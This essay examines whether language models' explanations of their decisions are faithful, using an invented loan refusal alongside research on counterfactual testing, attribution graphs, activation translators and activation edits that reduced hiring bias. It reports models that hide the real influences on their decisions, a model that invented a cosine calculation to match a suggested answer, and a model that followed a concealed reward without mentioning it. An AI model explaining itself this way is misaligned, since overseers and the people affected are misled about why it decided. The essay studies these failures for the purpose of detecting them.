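The researchers tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of cases about health, income, employment, marketing and moral dilemmas. They took the altered cases from real datasets instead of having a model write them, which avoids many of the problems with edited text. Every model's explanations helped, with gains of 11% to 37%, or about 4 to 11 percentage points of accuracy. This is good evidence that self-explanations are usually connected in some way to how a model decides.

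Some of that benefit would come from any sensible explanation. To find out how much, the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a model of a different family (Claude 4.5 instead of GPT-5, for example) that had given the same answer. The gain was 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points larger with the models' own explanations, even when the outside model was stronger. This suggests that models have some knowledge of themselves that other models lack. But the outside explanations produced roughly nine tenths of the gain, so most of the value apparently came from describing how a competent model would approach the case, which an outside model could also do.

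Between 5% and 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictor models made the wrong prediction after reading them. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue straight ahead and kill four men when swerving would have killed four women. It explained that it preferred not to take active measures, but it swerved when the researchers swapped the genders. On income and breast cancer, though, the misleading explanations mostly hid the influence of details such as education or radiation therapy, rather than sex, race or age. Explanations were least helpful on moral dilemmas, with a gain of 6%, and most helpful on diabetes, with 43%.

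Random variation also limits how much any explanation can help, because nobody can always predict a model that answers the same question differently each time. For two of the models, the researchers estimated that a perfect predictor would have reached gains of 78% and 91%. The actual gains were about 35%, so most of the shortfall from 100% had other causes.

In the loan case, a different postcode lowered the applicant's rejection rate from 84% to 66%, but rejection was still the more likely result. Someone who read an explanation that cited only her short employment would predict "reject" for both postcodes and be right most of the time. The explanation could therefore score well on this measure without mentioning the postcode, the influence she would most want to know about. A method that rewards good predictions on average will tend to favour explanations that cover the main factor, but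 a discriminatory influence is often a smaller factor that decides only borderline cases.

### Training models to describe themselves better

If ordinary training doesn't reward accurate self-description, developers could reward it directly. Plunkett and colleagues tried this in 2025. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to make choices, for example between flats, using random weights for features such as natural light and quiet surroundings. The models could then report these weights with some accuracy, although nobody had stated them. Further training on such reports made the models' self-descriptions more accurate, including for choices where the researchers had not set the weights.

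Also in 2025, Joglekar and colleagues trained a model to follow its answer with a "confession" saying whether it had complied with its instructions, and rewarded the confession only for honesty. This could help a lender whose prompt forbids the use of an address check whether the model complied, though a model can confess only what it can detect about itself. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* suggests that such training may carry over to explanations in general. It also found signs that explanations became more faithful during the later training of one open model, Olmo 3.

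Training a model to reason at greater length may not be enough to make it mention everything that influences its decisions. Arcuschin and colleagues compared QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, with a related model without that training, and found the same number of unmentioned influences on loan decisions in each, though the influences differed.

Chua and colleagues instead trained GPT-3.5 on prompts in which a user suggested an answer, teaching it to reproduce the reasoning it had written without the suggestion. This reduced the effect of suggested answers by 86% on new tasks, and the effect of other influences by an average of 37%, but it barely changed the model's sensitivity to the order of the options. The training made explanations more faithful mainly by reducing the unmentioned influence, so there was less to disclose. The loan applicant would benefit more from this than from being told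 truthfully that her postcode affected the decision.

The lender still has to run its own tests. Plunkett and colleagues knew whether the models' reports were right because they had chosen the weights themselves. Nobody chose the weight that the lender's model gives to 8 months in a job, so the only way to check the model's account is to change the file and see whether the decision changes. A lender that rents its model may also be unable to retrain it.

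### Could a useful explanation be enough?

In July 2026, Herrewijnen and colleagues argued that researchers should pay more attention to whether self-explanations are *actionable*, meaning they help people make informed decisions and act on them. They describe self-explanations as highly plausible and questionably faithful, but potentially very useful. For example, a self-explanation could translate technical findings into plain language or set out arguments for a human official to weigh.

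They also doubt that existing tests can establish faithfulness, because models answer differently from run to run, react to trivial changes in wording, and may respond oddly to unnatural edits. These are real problems, but a lender can reduce them by repeating runs, comparing the effects of edits with those of paraphrases, and changing single entries in a structured file. They also object that asking for an explanation may itself alter the decision. The lender can easily deal with this by running its tests with exactly the prompt it used for the original decision, including any request for reasons.

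They write in their paper that an unfaithful explanation "cannot be safely acted upon", and they treat usefulness as an addition to faithfulness, not a replacement for it. The loan case supports this. An applicant who reads that her debt counted against her can act on it by spending her savings to pay off half. The tests suggest that the system would still reject her about 82 times in 100, and she would have less money.

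The case for asking the model for its reasons is much stronger when a person makes the decision. A credit officer who really is making the decision can judge the model's argument about short employment on its merits, without knowing whether it caused the model's verdict. But the officer needs to be careful, because models' explanations can persuade people even when the models' answers are wrong, as studies cited by Herrewijnen and colleagues found.

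### The loan model's reasons against the tests

In the invented case, the lender stored everything the model wrote in its 100 runs of the unchanged file. It now counts the reasons given in the 84 rejections and compares them with the effects it has measured.

| Entry in her file | Rejections that cite it, out of 84 | Change tested | Drop in rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months in her job | 84 | 12 months | 62 points |
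| Existing debt | 71 | Half as much debt | 2 points, no detectable effect |
| Postcode | 0 | A different district | 18 points |

The tests confirm the first reason. The model always cites her short employment, and changing it makes a very large difference.

The model cites the applicant's debt in 71 of the 84 rejections, but halving the debt had no detectable effect. This result doesn't support the claim that debt was a reason for the rejections, although her short employment may have hidden some effect. In the 16 approvals, the model calls the same debt manageable. As in the pair of applications that differed only in religion, the model seems to describe the debt in whatever way suits its verdict.

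The postcode had an effect that the model never mentions. The lender adds a question to each of the 84 stored conversations, asking whether the applicant's postcode affected the decision, and the model answers "no" every time. This tells the lender almost nothing, because the system prompt instructs the model to disregard where the applicant lives, and "no" is the natural continuation whether or not the model complied. Counting how often a model repeats a statement measures its consistency, and here the repeated statement is false.

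### When to pass on the model's account, and in what words

The lender may always tell the applicant what the model wrote, provided that it presents the text as the system's output. It should present a reason as a cause of the decision only if a test on her own file supports it, and it should add any cause that the tests found and the model left out. If further runs confirm the postcode result, the lender could write:

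"Our system's output gave two reasons for rejecting your application: your 8 months in your current job and your existing debt. We tested both. If you had been in the job for 12 months, the system would have rejected you much less often. Halving your debt made no measurable difference. Your postcode also affected the result, although the output did not mention it and we had instructed the system to disregard it."

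The lender will be less comfortable sending this letter than the original, which cited only employment and debt. But now that it has run the tests, it can't honestly send the original again.

Sometimes the lender won't have any test results, for instance because the provider has withdrawn the model. It could then write: "The system produced the following text with its decision. We cannot confirm that it describes what determined the result." It should avoid phrases such as "the system rejected you because" or "the system considered", because they make claims about causes that haven't been tested. The warning should come before the model's text, not in a footnote, since people tend to believe fluent explanations.

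A lender might also decide that short employment and debt are good grounds for refusing the loan and adopt them as its own reasons. The lender would then have to justify the refusal on those grounds without using the model's account as support.

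## Looking inside the model

Changing the invented applicant's postcode lowered the rejection rate, but the model's stated reasons never included it. The lender's tests can't show how the model interpreted the postcode, because they only compare inputs with outputs. Someone who has the model's weights can also examine the numbers it computes in between.

### A score for every word

Input attribution gives each part of the input a score for its influence on the output. The best-known scores are Shapley values, which come from a 1953 result in game theory about sharing a team's winnings among players who contributed unequally. Here the players are parts of the input and the winnings are the rejection rate. Write v(S) for the rejection rate when the input contains only the parts in the set S and everything else has some neutral value. With n parts in total, the score of part i is

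φᵢ = sum over all sets S that lack i of [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

We add the parts one at a time, measure how much the rate changes when we add part i, and average that change over every possible order.

Two parts can be ordered in only two ways. In the invented case, the lender has already measured three of the four combinations of the policy clause and the applicant's time in her job. It now runs the fourth, 12 months in the job and no clause, and gets 19 rejections in 100.

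| | Clause removed | Clause present |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months in her job | 19 | 22 |
| 8 months in her job | 31 | 84 |

The clause adds 3 points if it is added first (19 to 22) and 53 if it is added second (31 to 84), so its Shapley value is the average, 28. The 8 months add 12 points if added first and 62 if added second, so their Shapley value is 37. The two values sum to 65, the difference between 19 and 84. Averaging removes the double counting that made the separate effects of 53 and 62 add up to an impossible 115. With 100 runs per cell, each value has a margin of error of about 8 points.

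But neither value describes anything that could happen to her. If she waits four months, her rejection rate falls by 62 points, not 37. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows how this can mislead people. It examines a proposal by researchers at the bank Wells Fargo to explain American credit refusals by naming the factors with the largest Shapley values. In the paper's example, a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit enquiries add 2.5.

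The method splits the 4 equally between two factors, so a letter with room for only two reasons leaves them out and names the late payments and the enquiries. But correcting either omitted factor would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either factor in the letter. If the bank's record of her credit use were wrong, the letter would give her no reason to check it.

Ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone has the opposite weakness, since it ignores two faults if either would have been enough for a penalty without the other. Shanklin and colleagues don't think the American rules settle which ranking to use. For an applicant deciding what to do next, the four rejection rates in the lender's table are more useful than the shares calculated from them.

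Computing Shapley values only requires rerunning the model, but the number of combinations doubles with every part, so software normally groups the words or samples some of the orders. Gradient methods take much less computation and score every token at once, but they require the model's weights. The model first turns each token into a vector, and these methods calculate the slope, which is how fast the score for "reject" would change if that vector moved slightly. A fact that matters a great deal can still have a slope near zero if the model's response to it has already levelled off.

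Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan proposed in 2017, deals with this by adding up the slopes along a straight path from a neutral input x′ to the real input x:

scoreᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂F/∂xᵢ at x′ + a(x − x′)] da

F is the model's score for "reject", and a runs from 0 (the neutral input) to 1 (the real one). The results add up to F(x) − F(x′), much as Shapley values do. However, the vectors along the path don't correspond to any words, so the method relies on the model's response to inputs it would never receive. Reasoning traces cause another problem. If the model writes "8 months is too short" before its verdict, the method will attribute much of the verdict to that sentence, and someone would have to trace the sentence back to the file separately.

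### Why the scores disagree

Each of these methods needs a neutral input, and the choice affects the scores. Wells Fargo's researchers illustrated theirs with a reference profile at a favourable 75th percentile on each measure. An ordinary applicant seems to have many defects compared with someone that strong. Shanklin and colleagues prefer a reference close to the approval threshold, because the letter is supposed to explain why the applicant was not approved. The official American commentary partly supports them, since one of its examples compares a refused applicant with people who scored at or slightly above the pass mark.

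Researchers also disagree about how to check the scores. One common check removes the parts an explanation names and measures how far the model's score falls, while another keeps only those parts and measures how much of the score remains. Suppose an application shows short employment, heavy debt and a missing document. Either or both of the first two raise the rejection rate from 0% to 80%, and the missing document adds another 10 points. An explanation naming only short employment does badly on the removal check, because the rate stays at 90% without it, but well on the other check, because short employment alone gives 80%. An explanation naming only the missing document does better on the removal check, where the rate falls by 10 points, but much worse on the other, where the rate is only 10%.

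Shanklin and colleagues prove that these two checks, and a third based on predicting the effects of small changes, can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. They argue that the checks test different claims. A high score can reasonably be read as "the decision depended on this" or as "this was enough for the decision", and you can't tell from a list of scores alone which one its author meant. That seems right, so a lender should never send anyone a list of highlighted words without stating what it changed and what it measured.

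In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues replaced the learned weights of image-recognition models with random numbers and found that some gradient-based explanation methods still highlighted nearly the same parts of an image. The highlights mostly reflected the image itself, so they couldn't explain what the models had learned to do with it.

### Tracing a circuit

Input attribution connects words to a verdict but leaves out everything in between. Each layer of the model converts the tokens' vectors into new ones, and the numbers in these vectors are called activations. A single activation rarely means anything recognisable, but a pattern across many of them, which researchers call a feature, often does. For instance, one feature might be active whenever a text is about Texas.

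Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic used features to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku produced particular answers, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They worked in four steps:

1. They trained a replacement for parts of the model, built from millions of features of which only a few are active at a time.
2. For a given prompt, they listed the active features and labelled each one by looking at other texts that activate it.
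3. They calculated how strongly each feature influenced later features and the answer, and drew the strongest links as a diagram called an attribution graph.
4. They suppressed or swapped features in the original model to see whether its answer changed as the graph predicted.

When researchers asked a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a graph of its internal steps ran from "Dallas" to "Texas" to "Austin". After they swapped the Texas features for California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". This showed that the model had used the intermediate step, although it never wrote "Texas".

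The same method can separate real reasoning from invented reasoning. The researchers gave the model a calculation that included the square root of 0.64, and the graph showed it working out the root as its text described. They then replaced the root with the cosine of 23,423, which the model can't calculate, and told it they had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was about 0.8, multiplied by 5 and confirmed the 4. The graph showed that it had got the 0.8 by dividing the suggested answer by 5, then presented it as the result of calculating the cosine. In a third version, without a suggested answer, the model gave a value for the cosine, but the graph showed no sign that it had calculated anything.

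They also asked the model to add 36 and 59. Inside the model, one path estimated the rough size of the sum while another computed its last digit, 5. When they asked how it got 95, the model described carrying the 1, the method taught in school.

These are the best demonstrations so far that someone can check a model's account of itself against its computation. But the researchers got satisfying insight from their graphs on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they considered even those successes partial. The replacement model doesn't reproduce the original perfectly, and the graphs don't explain why the model attends to one earlier token rather than another. Most of the prompts were a sentence or two long, while a loan decision involves a page of instructions, a file and a policy clause.

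Even if a graph fits the model's behaviour, other graphs may fit it too. Méloux and colleagues (2025) searched exhaustively through very small networks trained on simple logic problems. They found several circuits that each reproduced the same network's behaviour, and more than one algorithm that could describe a single circuit. Nobody can search a large language model that thoroughly. In a lawsuit over a refused loan, each side's expert might present a different graph that predicts the model's decisions equally well.

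### Translating activity into text

A newer approach trains one language model to describe another's activations in words. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built such a system at Anthropic from two copies of the model under study. The first copy, the verbaliser, receives one activation vector and writes a few short passages about it. The second, the reconstructor, reads only those passages and tries to rebuild the vector. Training rewards the pair for making the rebuilt vector close to the original, so the verbaliser gains from writing text that carries a lot of the vector's information. The measure of success is

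fraction explained = 1 − (average squared error of the rebuilt vector) / (average squared distance of vectors from their mean)

The score is 0 if the reconstructor does no better than always outputting the average vector, and 1 if it rebuilds every vector perfectly. The finished systems reached 0.6 to 0.8.

One of their cases resembles the postcode problem, because the model guessed something about a person from faint cues and treated that person differently without writing the guess down. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one conversation it replied in Russian, and the translations showed it treating the user as a Russian speaker well before the user mentioned vodka. Replacing "vodka" with "champagne" didn't stop the Russian reply. The researchers suspected faulty training data and found prompts that someone had translated into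 English without translating the answers.

The translations also contain invented details. To test how far to trust them, the researchers had another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, check each claim about the text Opus was reading against that text. Claims about the general theme were more often true than claims about names or quotations. With a passage on Korean history, for example, the verbaliser identified the subject but cited a chronicle the passage didn't mention. Claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim usually damaged the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too inconsistent to show whether a single claim was true. False claims were about as common at the end of training as at the start.

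The two copies might also have developed a private code, in which words didn't have their ordinary meaning. To test this, the researchers paraphrased the translations, shuffled their order and put them into French. The reconstructor did almost as well as before, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning.

All of these checks concern claims about the input, which anyone can compare with the file. They don't work for a claim such as "the model regards this district as risky", because there is nothing to compare it with. If something is missing from the translations, that is also only weak evidence that it was missing from the model's processing. In one safety test, Opus wrote that it suspected it was being tested, yet the suspicion was missing from translations taken from tokens right beside that statement.

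Activation oracles, a related tool, answer specific questions about an activation. An investigator could ask one whether the model was thinking about ethnicity. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording a question could move their oracles' scores on a test by 10%, and that the oracles confidently gave made-up answers. They consider an unprompted description stronger evidence, because a question about ethnicity already suggests the topic.

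A simpler tool, the Jacobian lens, uses one fixed calculation per layer to list concepts that a model represents in its middle layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that an improved version picks out the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably. They ask readers to treat this result like preliminary findings shared at a lab meeting.

### Present in the model, or used by it?

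Suppose a translation of the model's internal activity mentions the applicant's district at the point where the model reads her postcode. This shows only that the activity contains that information. A credit officer who reads the file also knows her address and may well ignore it. To show that the model used the information, someone has to change the activity without changing the file and see whether the verdict changes.

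Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this with a rhyme. They gave Opus the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it normally ended the next line with "rabbit". The translation at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers rewrote the translation so that it described a mouse and cheese, passed both versions through the reconstructor, and took the difference Δ between the two resulting vectors. They then added that difference to the model's own activation h, at that one token:

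h becomes h + α × |h| × Δ / |Δ|

where α sets the strength of the edit. When the edit was strong enough, the rabbit disappeared and the most common endings were "mouse" and "house". It worked only about half the time, and some of the resulting lines were garbled. Replacing the activation outright, which is a more exact test, had no effect on Opus.

The word "mouse" was in the rewritten text, so the edit might simply have made the model more likely to write it. A second experiment avoids this objection. A user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt indicated a reward for even ones, and Opus usually gave an even number without mentioning the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the translation and applied the difference in the same way. The model now gave odd numbers much more often, and more often than after an edit in a random direction. The comparison with a random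 edit is essential, because any large enough disturbance can change an answer. (The behaviour itself was fragile, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.)

In another case, they gave Opus a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculating tool rigged to return 492. Opus reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. According to the translations and an attribution graph, it had worked out the answer while reading the question, and that answer outweighed the tool's. A lender that deploys a model with an affordability calculator might wrongly assume that the calculator's figure had determined the result.

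### Biased hiring, and an edit that reduced it

The most relevant experiment for the loan case concerns job applications. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, began with a simple test from earlier research. Models read real CVs from information technology workers and decided whether to offer an interview. The researchers changed only the names, to suggest a Black or White, male or female candidate. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias, ranging from a short reminder about discrimination law to a detailed statement of fair hiring principles. In this test the instructions appeared to work, and interview rates were almost equal across the groups.

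The researchers then made the prompts more realistic by adding a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its public careers page. With Meta's details and the same instructions against bias, Mistral Small's gap between Black and White candidates grew from about 2 percentage points to 11. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. The gaps disappeared when the models reasoned briefly before answering, but returned when the models were told to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

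The gaps always favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men. They were about as large after the researchers deleted the language about diversity on Meta's page, which was one possible cause. In the mortgage experiments of Agarwal and colleagues, by contrast, minority neighbourhoods mostly did worse. An employer or lender can't safely guess which group its own system will favour, or rely on a fairness test that used a simpler prompt than the one it runs.

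The models' reasoning did not reveal the bias. Keyword searches and a review by GPT-4o found no mention of race or gender in it. The researchers also looked at 63 CVs on which Claude 4 Sonnet, with its trained reasoning switched on, changed its decision when the name changed. The model didn't acknowledge the candidate's race or gender in any of these cases.

Removing names didn't eliminate the bias either. The researchers took anonymous CVs and added one line saying that the candidate belonged to a college's alumni network. The college was either historically Black (Howard or Morehouse) or mostly White (Georgetown or Emory), and both pairs were of similar standing and in the same two cities. The models they tested favoured the candidates from the historically Black colleges.

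Karvonen and Marks then edited the activations of four open models with 12 to 27 billion weights. They started from an older set of invented decision scenarios, separate from the CVs, and did the following at every layer:

1. They averaged the model's activations over scenarios about White people, and again over the same kind of scenarios about Black people.
2. They took the difference between the averages, adjusted it for how much each number normally varies, and scaled it to length 1. This gives a direction u, which stands for race.
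3. They measured how far each average lies along u and took the midpoint, b.
4. Whenever the model read a CV, they moved every activation v to that midpoint: v′ = v − (v · u − b) × u.

For example, if the two groups average 2 and 6 along the direction, the midpoint is 4, and activations at 2.5 and 5.5 both move to 4. The rest of the activation stays the same, so the later layers still receive information about the candidate's skills and experience. The researchers did the same for gender.

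The edit usually brought the gaps below 1 point and always below 2.5. It lowered scores on a general knowledge test by less than half a point for two of the models and by 1.1 and 3.7 points for the other two. When a model had shown no bias before the edit, its acceptance rate changed by at most 1.8 points. Choosing the midpoint was important because deleting the direction left the Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers.

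The edit also shrank the gap between colleges, although the researchers had used no information about colleges to build it. Colleges differ in many ways besides racial makeup, and swapping their names can't show which difference a model responds to. Neutralising race removed most of the effect, which is good evidence that the models were inferring race from the college. This evidence isn't conclusive, because a direction computed from descriptions of Black and White people might also include things a model associates with race, such as social class.

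An earlier attempt by Nguyen and Tan cut racial bias in two smaller models by only about half, and the edit transferred poorly between prompts. So a provider would have to test such an edit on its own model and with each deployer's real prompt. Karvonen and Marks covered only two races and two genders, and most of their prompts lacked a detailed job description.

### Who can use these tools

A lender that rents its model through a commercial interface receives only text and sometimes token probabilities. It can estimate Shapley values by rerunning cases, but it can't calculate gradients or read or edit activations. The lender could examine an open model instead, but the findings would apply only to that model. It could also ask the provider to run the analysis, but the provider might refuse.

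A lender that runs a model with downloadable weights has more options. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released trained translators for several popular open models. Training one for the 27-billion-weight version of Gemma 3 took a day and a half on 16 high-end chips. The verbaliser writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so translating every token is impractical for texts longer than about 10,000 tokens, but a loan file is usually much shorter.

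Regulators may be able to get access that lenders can't. Article 92 of the AI Act allows the European Commission to request technical access to a general-purpose model so it can check the provider's compliance or investigate large-scale risks. The article doesn't entitle a rejected applicant to have her own case examined.

Even with full access, a regulator shouldn't expect a complete account of how a model reached a decision. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey announced that Anthropic's team had moved away from its long-standing aim of fully explaining how models work. His main reason is that present-day safety work needs interpretability, and he says it is increasingly urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that read a model's activations directly. The team now concentrates on work that could help with safety within about 18 months, including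 investigations into what led a model to misbehave. Google DeepMind's team made a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, according to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that individual claims in their translations of a model's activations can be false, so a court shouldn't accept a single translation as proof of why someone was refused a loan. But the need for such tools is growing, because reasoning traces may reveal less about future decisions than they do now. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

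The applicant could do little with an attribution graph. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) acknowledges that such tools "don't speak for themselves", and trained researchers have to interpret the results. Herrera distinguishes between users, who need an explanation they can understand, and regulators, who need one they can audit. The Court of Justice has held that sending someone a complex formula isn't an adequate explanation, and a diagram of several hundred features would be little better. The applicant needs one or two sentences about what an investigator found, and some assurance that the investigator tested it.

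### What a regulator could learn about the postcode

In the invented case, a regulator gets access to the model and takes up the applicant's complaint. It first repeats the postcode test with 400 runs of each version. The system rejects her 83% of the time with her own postcode and 66% of the time with one from the other district. The gap is 17 points, with an interval of about 11 to 23, which confirms the lender's earlier result.

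These reruns don't show why the postcode matters. Her district might be poorer than the other one, or have more residents from an ethnic minority, or have a postcode that resembles one in a fraud report in the model's training data. Careful reruns can narrow this down, as when Agarwal and colleagues compared neighbourhoods with similar incomes. But real districts differ in dozens of ways, and the regulator may not find two that differ only in the way it suspects matters.

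So the regulator translates the model's activity as it reads her file. At several adjacent tokens in and after the postcode, the translations mention a neighbourhood with many immigrants. One also describes her as a nurse, which is not in the file. The regulator ignores the detail about her job and treats the one about the neighbourhood as a hypothesis to test.

It then applies the method of Karvonen and Marks. It uses unrelated texts to compute one direction for minority ethnicity and another for neighbourhood income, and adds a random direction as a control. It neutralises each direction in turn and runs both postcodes 400 times.

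| Edit inside the model | Rejections with her postcode | Rejections with the other postcode | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 66% | 17 |
| Ethnicity neutralised | 70% | 67% | 3 |
| Neighbourhood income neutralised | 81% | 66% | 15 |
| Random direction | 84% | 66% | 18 |

Neutralising ethnicity reduces the gap by 14 points, with an interval of about 5 to 23. The other two edits make no detectable difference. Most likely, the model inferred something about ethnicity from her postcode and this counted against her, even though her file doesn't mention ethnicity and the prompt included an instruction to disregard where she lives.

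If the model had been responding to neighbourhood income, the lender would have had to answer for a system that did not follow an instruction. A response to ethnicity instead points to unlawful discrimination, possibly affecting everyone in the district. The regulator should still check whether its ethnicity direction also represents social class, and whether the result holds for other applicants' files.

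*Foundation Models for Oversight* (Steinhardt, 2026) describes a planned AI system for overseeing other models. The system should be able to answer almost the same question, whether a model treats users differently after inferring something about their identity. In July 2026 it was still a research plan, so for now a regulator would need its own specialists or the provider's to answer it.

The provider could also leave the ethnicity edit on for the lender's future cases, as long as it didn't harm other decisions. The system would then treat the applicant almost the same as someone in the other district, but it would still reject her about 70% of the time, mainly because she has been in her job for only 8 months.

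## Writing the explanation and checking it

The lender has tested the invented applicant's file in several ways and must now write to her. It could send either of the two letters below. The right-hand column marks each sentence as a recorded fact (shown in the stored record), a tested cause (found by changing something and rerunning the case) or a justification (a reason that may have had no influence on the model).

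### Two letters about one refusal

The first letter repeats the model's own reasons in a politer tone.

| Sentence | What it is |
|---|---|
| "We have assessed your application for €3,000 and cannot approve it." | Recorded fact |
| "You have been in your current job for only 8 months, and you have existing debt." | Recorded fact |
| "Short employment and existing debt can make it harder to keep up repayments." | Justification |
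| "We refused your application for these reasons." | None of the three: it claims a cause without a test |

The first three sentences are true. The last is about half right, since the tests support the 8 months but not the debt, and it leaves out the postcode.

The second letter is longer, but it still fits on a page.

| Sentence | What it is |
|---|---|
| "Our system read the amount you asked for, your time in your job, your existing debt and your postcode, along with our policy clause on jobs held for under 12 months." | Recorded fact |
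| "Of the rules we tested, that clause counted most against you: without it, the system rejected you 31 times in 100 instead of 84." | Tested cause |
| "If you had been in your job for 12 months, it would have rejected you about 22 times in 100." | Tested cause |
| "Halving your debt made no measurable difference." | Tested, with no effect found |
| "Your postcode also counted against you, although we had told the system to disregard where you live. With a postcode from another district, it rejected you 66 times in 100." | Tested cause |
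| "We are careful about lending to people who have recently started a job, because new jobs end more often than established ones." | Justification |
| "The system approved your unchanged application 16 times in 100, so we cannot be certain what decided the run that counted." | Recorded fact, from the reruns |
| "You can ask for a person to decide your case afresh, give us your point of view, contest the decision or complain to the data protection authority. We have kept the record so that the authority can check this letter." | Her options |

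The lender could keep the marks in the letter as short headings, such as "What the system read" and "What made a difference". The headings would also help the letter's writer keep tested causes separate from the lender's opinion of its own rule.

A language model could draft the letter from the test results, but someone should check its advice against those results. Arunkumar V scored models on whether their explanations of a fixed refusal told people what to change. Letting the models reason first helped a lot, but it helped less as the number of independent reasons for the refusal grew.

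### What the honest letter costs the lender

After reading the first letter, the applicant might pay off some debt and wait. After reading the second, she might call a lawyer.

If people from an ethnic minority make up much of her district, a postcode effect can amount to discrimination even if nobody at the lender intended it. The Court of Justice considered a similar case in 2015, about the electricity company CHEZ. The company had mounted its meters at least six metres above the ground in a Bulgarian district where mostly Roma people lived, and at normal height elsewhere. The Court held that this could be ethnic discrimination, even against a shopkeeper in the district who was not Roma. Under EU law, once someone establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the company has to prove that there was none. A letter in which the lender itself reports an 18-point gap would give her much of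 what she needs to establish those facts.

So a lender that tests thoroughly and reports what it finds risks a lawsuit, while a competitor that never ran a test can send the first letter in good faith. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) uses a refused loan as its standard example of this conflict. When engineers debug their own model, everyone involved wants the true explanation, but a bank that expects a customer to use its explanation against it would prefer one she can't contest.

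In 2012 the Court of Justice held that an employer's refusal to give a rejected job applicant any information could count among the facts that suggest discrimination. But the first letter does give some information, and it looks quite forthcoming. A legal duty to test for protected characteristics and their proxies, and to give a regulator the results whatever they show, would probably do more than this ruling, because lenders would no longer gain by not knowing the results.

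Until then, a lender that finds a postcode effect should at least withdraw the refusal and have a credit officer decide the case without seeing the postcode. That may well cost less than defending a claim over €3,000. The lender would still owe the applicant a true account of the first decision, but she would have less reason to sue over it.

### The case for good reasons instead of causes

The first letter is poor, but some legal scholars would defend a better version, in which the lender gives sound reasons under its rules and doesn't try to report what happened inside the model.

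Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, makes this argument about credit scoring. He uses a distinction from the philosophy of science between the context of discovery (how someone arrived at a conclusion) and the context of justification (the argument they then give for it). Intuition or bias may influence a judge's verdict, but we assess the written judgment by whether the facts and the law support it, and nobody asks for a record of the judge's neurons firing. Górski thinks that much technical explanation of AI is like giving people that record.

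He also compares a bank that uses a credit score with a judge who calls an expert witness. Polish courts rarely depart from expert opinions, but a judge can't just write that an expert has decided the case. The bank should likewise set out the facts, the legal and contract provisions that apply, and an argument leading from them to the refusal. He calls a system that supports this "justifiable AI".

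In the loan case, such a letter would quote the clause, apply it to the 8 months and explain why the lender has the rule. The applicant could then argue that the rule is unfair or doesn't cover her, which is an advantage. *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects* (Kolarova and Schmude, 2025) also stresses that people contesting a decision need to see its rationale as well as how the system works.

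That argument may be harder for a lender to write than it sounds. *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* (Prajescu and Confalonieri, 2025) describes how to set out a legal precedent as three rules, one favouring each side and a third that settles which of them takes priority. The invented lender could easily write the first two, that short employment counts against an applicant and that a small loan counts in her favour. It has no third rule, because it left that weighing to the model. If it makes one up after the refusal, it is justifying the decision with a rule that didn't exist when the system decided.

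Slosser and Olsen (2025), in *Why AI's lack of motivation doesn't preclude legal explainability*, go further than Górski. Writing about public authorities, they argue that "what matters is the quality of the justificatory reasons, and only that". In their view, an official's real motives are hidden and may have nothing to do with what makes the decision lawful. The legally relevant reasons are the institution's, which any competent official should be able to reconstruct. If a model can write reasons as good as an official's, Slosser and Olsen see no ground for demanding more from it.

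### Why a sound reason is not enough

A justification can be well argued and still hide discrimination. Górski himself notes that an explanation may show someone that a model discriminates by age, which she can then use in court. She could not learn this from a letter that justified the decision by her income.

Prajescu and Confalonieri report that in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax authority's risk model was twice as likely to flag people with dual nationality as possible fraudsters, and the authority then demanded money back from the families it suspected. If an official had found a genuine mistake in one family's paperwork, a letter citing it would have justified the demand, but the family would not have learned why the authority was checking them and not their neighbours.

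The comparison with human judges is weaker than it looks, since courts settle for a judge's written reasons partly because nobody can rerun a judge's decision. Slosser and Olsen are right that people can't reliably report their own motives. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) notes that people have given convincing reasons for choices whose outcomes experimenters had secretly switched. *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (2017) recommended holding AI to roughly the human standard of explanation "for the present", and allowed that a different standard might suit it later. The standard should probably be higher for AI, because a model's decision can easily be rerun.

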